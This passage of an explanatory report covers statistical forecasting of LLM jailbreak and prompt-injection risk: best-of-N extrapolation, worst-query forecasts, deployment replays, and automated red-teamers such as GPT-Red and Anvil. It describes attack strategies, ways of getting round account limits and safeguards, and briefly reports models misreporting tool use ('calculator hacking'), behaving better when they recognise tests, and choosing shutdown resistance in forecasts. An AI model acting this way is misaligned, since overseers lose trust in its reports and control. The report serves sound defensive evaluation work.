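After N tries, the goals an attacker has not yet achieved are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/N per try. At 1,000 tries, it makes no difference whether an easy goal had a 10% or 50% chance per try, because the attacker achieved it long before. Growth in success at large N therefore depends on how many goals are very hard, while the average success rate per try depends mainly on the easy goals.

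### SABER and the Beta distribution

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate after N tries, ASR@N, rose with N, and that −log(ASR@N) plotted against N was close to a straight line on log-log axes. The slope differed a lot between attacks, targets and judges, and nobody could predict it in advance.

SABER, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derives almost the same curve from an assumption about how success chances vary between goals. It assumes that they follow a Beta distribution, in which the density of goals with chance θ is proportional to

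θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The average chance is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the goals crowd towards zero, and a smaller α means more crowding.

A goal with chance θ survives N independent tries with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that remain:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

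ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

The third chatbot in the table has α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the first bracket 1.69. At 1,000 tries, N^(−0.4) is 0.063, so about 11% of the goals remain unachieved and ASR@1000 is about 0.89. The approximation is inaccurate when N is very small. At N = 1 it gives a negative ASR, while the exact formula gives 0.09.

Each tenfold increase in tries divides the remaining share by 10^α. That is 2.5 if α is 0.4, but only 1.6 if α is 0.2. A larger α therefore means that the attacker gets through the remaining goals faster. (The paper remarks at one point that a small α means fast growth, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

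To estimate α and β, the tester makes n tries at every goal, counts the successes, and finds the values that make those counts most probable. A goal that failed 100 times then counts as one whose chance is probably small, not as one whose chance is zero. The version of SABER that usually works best takes only α from this fit and starts from the measured ASR@n:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

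This is the anchored version. It doesn't use β, and starting from a measured value corrects some of the error when the Beta distribution fits badly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

SABER's developers tested it on 159 harmful requests with three attack programs, two targets (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, making 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 tries at every request, enough to measure ASR@1000 accurately. They then drew 100 of those tries per request at random, made a forecast from them, and repeated the draw five times.

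The forecasts missed ASR@1000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points, according to both the abstract and the errors listed for the 12 combinations. The introduction gives 1.25 for the same comparison. A simpler method, which treated each request's measured success rate as its true chance of success, missed by 12.04 points. It gave a request that had failed 100 times no chance of succeeding later, so its predicted ASR@1000 was hardly any higher than ASR@100.

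The average error makes SABER look slightly more accurate than it is, because in several combinations nearly every request succeeded and there was little left to predict. The largest error was 6 points, for a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. That forecast overstated the share of requests that would still fail by about half, at 17.5% instead of 11.4%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which made the targets look safer than they were, and two were too high.

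A comparison of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini shows why the exponent α matters. A trained attacker model called ADV-LLM succeeded more often with a single try than the attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, but by 15 tries the order had reversed. At 1,000 tries, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the Best-of-N attack on 93%. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the Best-of-N attack. ADV-LLM had more requests on which it nearly always worked, but also more on which it hardly ever did.

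The formula can also be inverted to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to achieve a given share of the goals. From 200 tries per request, SABER estimated that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 tries in three cases. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and the last is hardly one, since 223 is only slightly more than the 200 tries already made.

A tester with a fixed number of tries gets the most accurate estimates by spreading them over many goals. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten tries at each of 1,000 goals. On the real data, 80 requests with ten tries each gave an average error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.46 for 40 requests with 20 tries each and 3.42 for 159 requests with five each.

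### Goals that never succeed in the test

Under a Beta distribution, every goal has some chance of success above zero, so ASR@N always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. No test of 100 tries can check this. In reality, some goals may be impossible for a particular attack, perhaps because a filter blocks every version of the request.

SABER's developers suggest an extension in which a share π of goals has a success chance of exactly zero and the rest follow a Beta distribution. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate, because a goal with a chance of zero looks much like one with a chance of 0.0001, which will fail 100 times in a row 99% of the time. Over 10,000 tries, the goal with a chance of 0.0001 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

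Even with many goals, success at larger attack budgets can remain uncertain. Suppose the museum's treasure hunt has 100 riddles, each with its own answer to protect. In 100 tries per riddle, the tester obtains 40 of the answers and never obtains the other 60. If those 60 are impossible to obtain, ASR@10,000 is 40%. If each has a 0.0001 chance of being obtained per try, ASR@10,000 is 78%. Even with that chance, all 6,000 tries at the 60 riddles would fail 55% of the time, so the result gives no good reason to prefer 40% to 78%.

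More tries would settle this question. With 500 tries at each of the 60 riddles, the tester would have a 95% chance of at least one success if each try had a 0.0001 chance of succeeding. But the same problem would arise if the chance were one in a million and the attacker had a million tries.

The confidence intervals from the Python package on Microsoft's page for the paper don't cover this uncertainty. The anchored version's interval allows only for error in α and is calculated as if the measured ASR@n were exact and the Beta distribution were correct. A tester can get a better idea of the uncertainty by reporting forecasts made with and without impossible goals. If the tester has access to the model's weights, importance sampling of the kind Angell and colleagues used can sometimes measure the small chances directly, at least for a fixed prompt.

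### Later tests of the Beta distribution

SABER's developers found that the Beta distribution fitted their success counts acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests succeeded almost always or almost never.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, had the same trouble in a more serious form. They attacked three models protected by a published defence, with 100 goals and 100 tries at each, and tried to forecast ASR@1000. Many goals never succeeded, so they used a Beta distribution with an added share of impossible goals:

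| Target | Measured at 100 tries | Fitted curve at 100 tries | Forecast for 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

All three forecasts for 1,000 tries are below what the attack had already achieved in 100, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues discarded the forecasts and blamed the two-peaked pattern of success chances, with some goals succeeding on nearly every try and many succeeding rarely. They fitted their curves differently from SABER, so this doesn't test SABER directly, but it shows why testers should check that a curve reproduces the data behind it before extrapolating. The anchored version of SABER always matches the data at its starting point because it begins from the measured value, so a tester who uses it should also look at the unanchored curve.

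The measured value can be unreliable too. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on Gemma-2-9B with a new random seed and different hardware. The success rate per try fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the share of goals achieved within 100 tries fell from 15% to 8%. Each run had only about 20 successes in 10,000 tries, so the number of different goals achieved depended largely on chance.

An early version of the same study had a more basic fault. One attack sent the same message every time, and the target always returned its most likely answer, so the 100 tries were one try repeated. Every stored reply looked normal. The researchers now recommend counting the distinct replies to each goal and dividing by N. A result well below 1 may mean the tries were repeats, though a filter that always returns the same refusal will also produce a low result.

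In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the Beta distribution has the wrong shape for very hard goals. Biroli attacked two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests, fitted several curves to results from up to 100 variations of each request, and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 tries per request. A Beta curve steepens at first and then settles at a fixed exponent, α. On the larger model, under the stricter of two judges, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at around 30 tries to 0.65 at around 3,000 and was still rising. A tenfold increase in tries divided the share of requests that had not yet succeeded by about 1.3 when the exponent was 0.13 and by about 4.5 when it was 0.65.

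Biroli's alternative is close to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the success chances follow a bell curve. It tends to have fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution with the same average difficulty and spread. In six comparisons (two models, three ways of labelling successes), its forecasts of the remaining share were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, compared with 1.25 to 1.9 for the Beta curve. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast that holds it fixed will be too low, as SABER's forecasts usually were.

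To fit the new curve, Biroli drew 300 answers to each of the 100 variations. That is 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the 10,000-try run that the curve was meant to predict. The attacks consisted of random noise, mostly added to the language model's internal representation of the request, and Biroli does not expect the statistical model to describe attacks that improve a message step by step. The result is good evidence against a fixed exponent for this kind of attack, but weaker evidence that a log-normal curve would do better for other kinds.

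### Judges and small goal sets

The judge's false successes also build up over a large budget. Biroli had two judges label the same answers from the smaller model. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%. A person who checked a sample of 500 answers found that only 14% of those flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second.

The first judge's labels were least accurate on the hardest requests, where accuracy mattered most. For the 20 hardest requests, the person labelled 97 answers that only the first judge had flagged and found two of them harmful. By that judge's labels, all 400 requests succeeded within 10,000 tries. When both judges had to agree, 39 requests never succeeded, and 43 never did on the larger model. A forecast based on the first judge's labels would mostly have predicted how often that judge mislabels answers to hard requests.

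The number of goals also limits how far a forecast can go. With 159 goals, a single goal is 0.6% of the total, so the test gives little evidence about whether an attacker would achieve 99% or 99.9% of a larger population. Near the end of a long run, the share of goals not yet achieved depends on one or two of the hardest goals, and it falls exponentially because each of those goals has a fixed chance of success per try. Other researchers had reported a switch from a power law to exponential growth at large budgets. Biroli found that the switch came later when the test set had more goals, which suggests that it reflects the size of the test set and not a change in how the model fails.

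### Forecasting the worst of many queries

An attack can grow through more attempts at a fixed list of goals. A deployed model also receives a growing number of different queries, and one of them may be far more effective than any query in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast this worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

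ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so any forecast of the score converts back into a valid probability. If the high scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, then the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Setting that share to 1/n gives

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the resulting score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

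Suppose the museum's tester measures 1,000 messages. The best has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the tenth best has one in a million, and the ten scores lie on a straight line. The best message marks the top thousandth of messages and the tenth best marks the top hundredth, so the score rises by about 0.41 each time messages become ten times rarer. Extending the line another hundredfold, to 100,000 messages, gives a worst-query risk of about 1.7%, or one leak in 60 answers, which is far higher than the one in 10,000 measured for the best message in the test.

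The forecast is sensitive to the few highest scores. If the highest-scoring message had a probability of one in 50,000 instead, the line through the same two points would forecast a probability of about one in 760 for the worst of 100,000 messages, so a fivefold change in one measurement would change the forecast 13-fold. Fitting all ten scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### How the query forecasts performed

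Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they scored each query by the probability that the target would give one specific short answer, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training.

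The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The curve mostly reflected ordinary queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

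They also forecast how many queries would pass a threshold that none in the test had passed, such as eliciting a key word of the answer more than half the time. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, and the simpler method's by a factor of several thousand. Forecasts of aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20.

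Checking for one specific answer can miss harmful help, since a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key word. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. However, the probabilities were larger and the extrapolations shorter, so the low error does not show that the method generally works better on realistic answers.

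The method also applies to failures that nobody is trying to cause. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, and forecast which sets would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick multiple-choice answers such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by about 15% on average. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do with real tools.

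### Choosing between a cheap and a costly attacker model

A tester can use the same forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester looking for the single most effective query, who can generate queries with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed that a Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query, so the same budget might buy 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet.

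The tester sees 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, extends both lines to the number of queries the budget allows, and picks the model with the higher forecast. Over 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, this method picked the better model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

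A gain of nine percentage points is modest, and the 223 combinations reuse the same queries, so they provide less evidence than 223 separate experiments. Still, many of the wrong choices made little difference because the two models would have done about equally well. In one example, Sonnet wrote more effective queries and improved faster with extra queries, but Haiku was the better choice, as forecast, because the same money bought ten times as many Haiku queries. A tester who compared the models on equal numbers of queries would have chosen Sonnet.

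In this experiment the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations. That makes them more cautious safety estimates than SABER's, though neither method's bias is reliable.

### More tries and better attackers

Both methods extrapolate to more draws from the attack distribution the tester sampled. They don't predict what happens when the attacker switches to a better distribution.

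For GPT-4.1-mini, SABER used 100 tries per request with ADV-LLM to forecast an ASR@1000 of 74.3%, close to the true figure of 75.2%. But Jailbreak-R1, another attack program in the same study, succeeded on 98.8% of the requests in only 200 tries each. By SABER's formula, ADV-LLM would need roughly 20 million tries per request to reach even 95%. The forecast was accurate for ADV-LLM but would have badly understated the risk from an attacker with 1,000 tries who could use Jailbreak-R1 instead.

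Fitting α for several attacks and reporting the highest forecast at the budget of interest avoids part of this problem. The forecast still covers only the tested attacks, and an adaptive attacker may find a different one.

Jones and colleagues state the same restriction explicitly: they assume that test and deployment queries come from one distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. If the highest values start to rise faster than the line predicts, either the line was wrong or the queries have changed, and the developer can make a new forecast before a failure occurs.

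How far a forecast extrapolates matters even if the attacks stay the same. SABER's main test went from 100 tries to 1,000, and Biroli's went from 100 variations to 10,000. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about a thousand times beyond their test set. A forecast from 100 tries to a million would go ten times further than theirs, and nobody has compared these curves with real counts in that range.

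## Whether results hold for real attackers

A forecast for a million tries still describes the attack program that the tester ran, but the museum wants to know about the people who will attack its chatbot. Suppose those people make a share v(a) of their attempts with attack family a and succeed with probability q(a). Their overall success rate is

Σ v(a) q(a),

where the sum runs over every family that any of them uses. The test estimates Σ w(a) p(a) over the families on its list. The two rates could be equal by luck. To expect them to be close, the tester needs a list that includes the families real attackers use, weights w that match their habits v, and success rates p that match their success rates q.

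### What has to match

In the three-family example, Model 1 fails 2.5% of the time under the weights from the attack logs. Suppose 5% of real attacks come from an unlisted fourth family that works half the time, while the rest follow the logged mix. The real failure rate is then 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 4.9%. More attempts with the three listed families would not reveal this higher rate.

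A complete list of attack families must still be weighted, and two plausible sets of weights ranked the models in opposite orders. Even with the right list and weights, the success rate within a family depends on who is attacking. For example, a contest winner and a casual attacker can both pretend to be a curator and get very different results.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The attacker in AutoPI, the tool that works through a taxonomy of techniques, knows the user's current task and learns after each attempt whether it worked. Damianakis and Psounis chose conditions that favor the attacker because they expose the weaknesses that remain in well-defended systems. They note that a real attacker rarely knows the target's setup and risks detection with each failed attempt. The success rates they report are therefore not an estimate of the risk in actual use or an upper bound on what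 other attackers could achieve.

A persistent attacker may also get around per-account limits by using many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. If the museum blocks an account after ten failed messages, an attacker with 50 accounts still gets 500 tries. The attempt budget in the test should match the attacker's total rather than the limit for one account.

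### Replaying ordinary conversations

Ordinary users are the easier case because a developer has records of what they do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's records to predict how often new models would misbehave. They drew a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used automatic graders to find the share of replies with a given misbehaviour, and this share was their prediction. After the release, they checked the prediction by running the same graders on the new model's real conversations.

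The sample already reflects what users ask, so nobody has to choose weights. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. The predictions did include a change to the method that they had made after the model's release. They compared the replays with two simpler ways of predicting the rates:

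- OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted scores on these prompts into predicted rates by using the relationship between scores and real rates for earlier models. This was possible for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the replays gave the better prediction for six of them.
- The other method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replays did better for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average over all 20. Many rates had barely changed, which made the old rate hard to beat.

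The replays were more useful when rates did change. They correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes that were at least 1.5-fold, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

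To find what caused the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than the quality of the simulation.

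Models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave better as a result. Replays also reduce this problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional test scenarios. If a target recognises an invented attack scenario and becomes more careful, the measured p will be too low.

The method cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. For kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had defined in advance, the paper used a higher threshold of about one in 33,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and OpenAI still considers red teaming necessary for such risks.

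A developer without its own conversation records can start from public ones. In OpenAI's test, predictions based on 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Hostile users in past traffic

The same replays represent attackers less well, partly because attackers are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, 300,000 replays will include about three attacks.

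The records also leave out traffic that is likely to include attackers. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Most of these users are harmless, but someone planning serious misuse has good reason to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission.

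A replay also fixes what the attacker does. Suppose a visitor asked the museum's old chatbot for the prize code, was refused, and left. The new chatbot might refuse in a way that prompts a second message, but the replay stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. That is more reassuring for typical users than for attackers, who are trying to defeat the model.

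Finally, the old attacks exploited weaknesses of the old model. The developer may have repaired those weaknesses, and nobody has yet had time to look for new ones. Replaying last year's attacks will therefore often make a new model look safer than it will be once attackers have had a few months to work on it.

### What attackers try

Damianakis and Psounis provide the best comparison of attack mixes. They sorted 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several live defences, into the six classes of their taxonomy. The table compares these with the 4,663 benchmark templates and the 13 disclosed incidents described earlier.

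| Class | Benchmark templates | Contest templates | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

Some of the gap between the benchmarks and the contest comes from one benchmark, ASB. It supplies 43% of the benchmark templates and contains almost no obfuscation or social engineering. Without ASB, about half of the remaining templates would use social engineering, not far below the contest's 67%. Fewer than 10% would use obfuscation, so the gap in obfuscation is much more convincing.

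The contest figures describe what people tried, whether or not it worked. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another contest achieved their goal. Contestants may also have used obfuscation because LLMail-Inject's filters checked the text for signs of an attack. Obfuscation appeared in only one of the 13 disclosed incidents, although that sample is small and overrepresents systems connected to tools.

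Because the classes overlap within attacks, none of the columns can serve directly as weights.

Other sources show how common attacks are, but not how often they succeed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 hidden instructions aimed at AI systems, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement showing that malicious hidden instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

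Developers' reports on misuse describe real attackers' aims and methods. Anthropic's September 2026 report presents case studies of operations that its staff "identified and disrupted" over eight months, according to *Security*, an index of the company's announcements. Testers can use such cases to add attack families to their lists, but not to weight them, because nobody knows how many operations the staff did not identify.

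### Attacks that nobody detected

Filters that miss one attack family more often than others distort the weights, as the earlier example with the attack logs showed. Logs can also distort the success rate within a family if successful attacks are harder to notice than failed ones.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts on the museum's chatbot and 100 succeed. The filter flags half of the 900 failures, because the chatbot's refusals draw attention to them, but only ten of the successes, because those look like ordinary conversations. The log then contains 460 attempts with ten successes, a success rate of 2.2% instead of the true 10%. Disclosed incidents have the opposite bias and overstate the success rate, since hardly anyone publishes an attack that failed.

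Comparing two separate ways of detecting attacks can show roughly how many both missed. Suppose the filter finds 60 attacks, staff who read visitors' complaints find 40, and 24 attacks are on both lists. The filter found 24 of the staff's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all attacks, the total is 60/0.60, or 100. The two lists contain 76 different attacks, so both methods missed the other 24.

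Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other attack to be on the other list. But an attack subtle enough to fool the filter will often fool the staff too, in which case the true total is above 100. Reading a random sample of all conversations avoids this problem but takes a lot of work when attacks are rare.

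### GPT-Red and human testers

Because data on real attackers are limited, developers often compare their automated attackers with human testers instead. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defending models. On an internal copy of a public contest with hidden instructions, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Its training had not included these scenarios or goals.

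OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many tries or hours each side had, so part of the gap could come from one side having more. The two percentages also don't show whether GPT-Red succeeded in every scenario that the humans did. If all the human successes were in scenarios where GPT-Red failed, the two together would have succeeded in 97% of the scenarios.

GPT-Red has also succeeded outside a test environment. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, and a close simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: lowering the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real system, but an outside attacker would rarely have such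 an accurate simulation.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test environments were new to the model, but the attacker was the same one used in training. A person who attacks differently might succeed far more often.

### Anvil and the bug bounties

Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks through bug bounties. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company was concerned in February 2026 that future attackers might be more sophisticated than these programmes could simulate. It set out to build an automated attacker that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together.

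In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had met this goal. The test used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

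Anthropic named the system Anvil in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes it in more detail. Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions at once, each changing its requests after seeing how the target responds. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

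The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) had looked even more reassuring, reporting that over 1,700 hours of red teaming produced no attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anvil's results don't contradict that finding, because the measure of success was different, but they show that many hours of failed human attacks can be weak evidence about what a stronger attacker could do.

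The gap in speed was largest in a test of whether Claude would reveal its hidden reasoning. 智东西 reports that Anvil found a substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks that Anvil and the experts found were about equally severe.

### Whether a stronger attacker sets an upper limit

If an automated attacker did at least as well as every human on every goal, its success rate would be an upper limit on theirs. Anvil came close to this in the biology test, where it matched or beat the best human in all 24 combinations. But the comparison covers only eight questions and the people who took part in those bounties, not the state-sponsored teams that Anthropic also wants to stop.

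The humans and Anvil also used partly different strategies. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from both sides into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of them, only humans used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil may have used some of the 18 in attacks outside the sample. The strategies that only humans used were weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used.

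After a chatbot is trained to resist the strongest attack strategy, a weaker one can become the most important. Suppose an automated attacker obtains 60% of the museum's secrets by claiming to be staff, while human visitors obtain 10% by making puns. The automated rate is then an upper limit on the human rate. The museum trains its chatbot to resist false claims to be staff, and the automated rate falls to 2%. Visitors who make puns still obtain 10%, so the automated rate is no longer an upper limit.

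GPT-5.6 may be in this position, because OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to attack through images. OpenAI leaves both kinds of attack to human testers.

The rules of a test can also exclude methods that real attackers use. In a cybersecurity test, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the protected model did every step, and Anvil met that standard in all 24 combinations. This rule makes sense for measuring the safeguards of one model. But a criminal can use a second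 model too, so a test of the real risk should include that approach as an attack family.

Anvil also has advantages that most attackers lack. It has tools for probing the classifier's scores, and the Claude model behind it runs without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic turned those safeguards on, they blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions. Anvil's success rate therefore probably overestimates how often typical attackers would succeed, though the best attackers might still exceed it.

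For many attackers, the effort an attack takes may matter more than whether it is possible. In the same cybersecurity tests, most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. On the hardest benchmark, it averaged about 2,800 messages per task. If a developer closed each account after 500 suspicious messages, an attacker who needed 2,800 would have to use six accounts. Some people would give up, but an organisation with a network of fraudulent accounts probably would not.

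### Attackers who move to what works

Even if the tester measures today's mix of attacks perfectly, the mix will change as attackers learn. The three-family example shows how quickly this can happen. Attackers start with the logged weights of 90%, 8% and 2%. In each later round, every attacker copies the family of a randomly chosen successful attack from the round before.

Against Model 1, the three families contribute 0.009, 0.008 and 0.008 to the initial failure rate of 0.025. In the second round, their shares of the attacks are therefore 36%, 32% and 32%. Family C has gone from 2% of attacks to almost a third, and the failure rate rises to 16%:

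| Round | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 38% | 22% |

Model 1 is safer only in the first round. These attackers only copy one another. An attacker who also improved each message would raise the success rates within the families.

Developers who test with a fixed collection of attacks can't see either change. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2025 study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In that study, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

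Anthropic's work on hidden reasoning allows a rare comparison of fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and real ones. As the company improved its classifiers, it tracked all three, and 智东西 reports the results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
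| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. The miss rate for fixed attacks fell almost 80-fold, while the success rate of real attacks on Opus 5 fell by just over half. Someone who relied on the fixed attacks would have greatly overestimated how well that model was protected against attacks by its users.

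Anthropic was changing other protections at the same time, so the classifiers may have caused only part of the fall in real traffic. The company can also count only the extraction attempts it recognises. Still, few other published results compare a red-team test with what happened in real use.

### Planning for the worst family

Testers can account for attackers who adapt by assuming the worst possible weights. For each model, they find the weights that give the highest failure rate, then choose the model for which that rate is lowest. Game theorists call this the minimax choice.

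A weighted average can't be higher than the largest value being averaged, so the worst weights put every attack in the family with the highest failure rate. That rate is 0.40 for Model 1 and 0.25 for Model 2, so minimax favours Model 2. If the list of families is complete and the measured rates apply to real attackers, Model 2's failure rate can't exceed 0.25 under any mix of attacks.

The objection to minimax is that it doesn't use what the tester knows about which attacks are likely. Suppose a third model fails 24% of the time against every family. Minimax ranks it above Model 2, whose worst-case failure rate is 25%. But under the logged weights, Model 2 fails only 3.8% of the time. Choosing the third model would therefore lower the worst-case rate by one percentage point but allow about six times as many successful attacks.

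That trade may be worth making when a single successful attack would be disastrous, but not when most attackers copy familiar methods and each success does little harm.

### Letting the weights vary within limits

A middle course is to start from the best available weights and calculate how high the failure rate could be if they were wrong by a limited amount. For example, the tester could allow each family's weight to be at most double its logged value.

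To find the highest possible rate, the tester raises the weights in order of failure rate, starting with the worst family. C goes from 2% to 4% and B from 8% to 16%, which leaves 80% for A. Model 1's failure rate is then

0.04 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.040.

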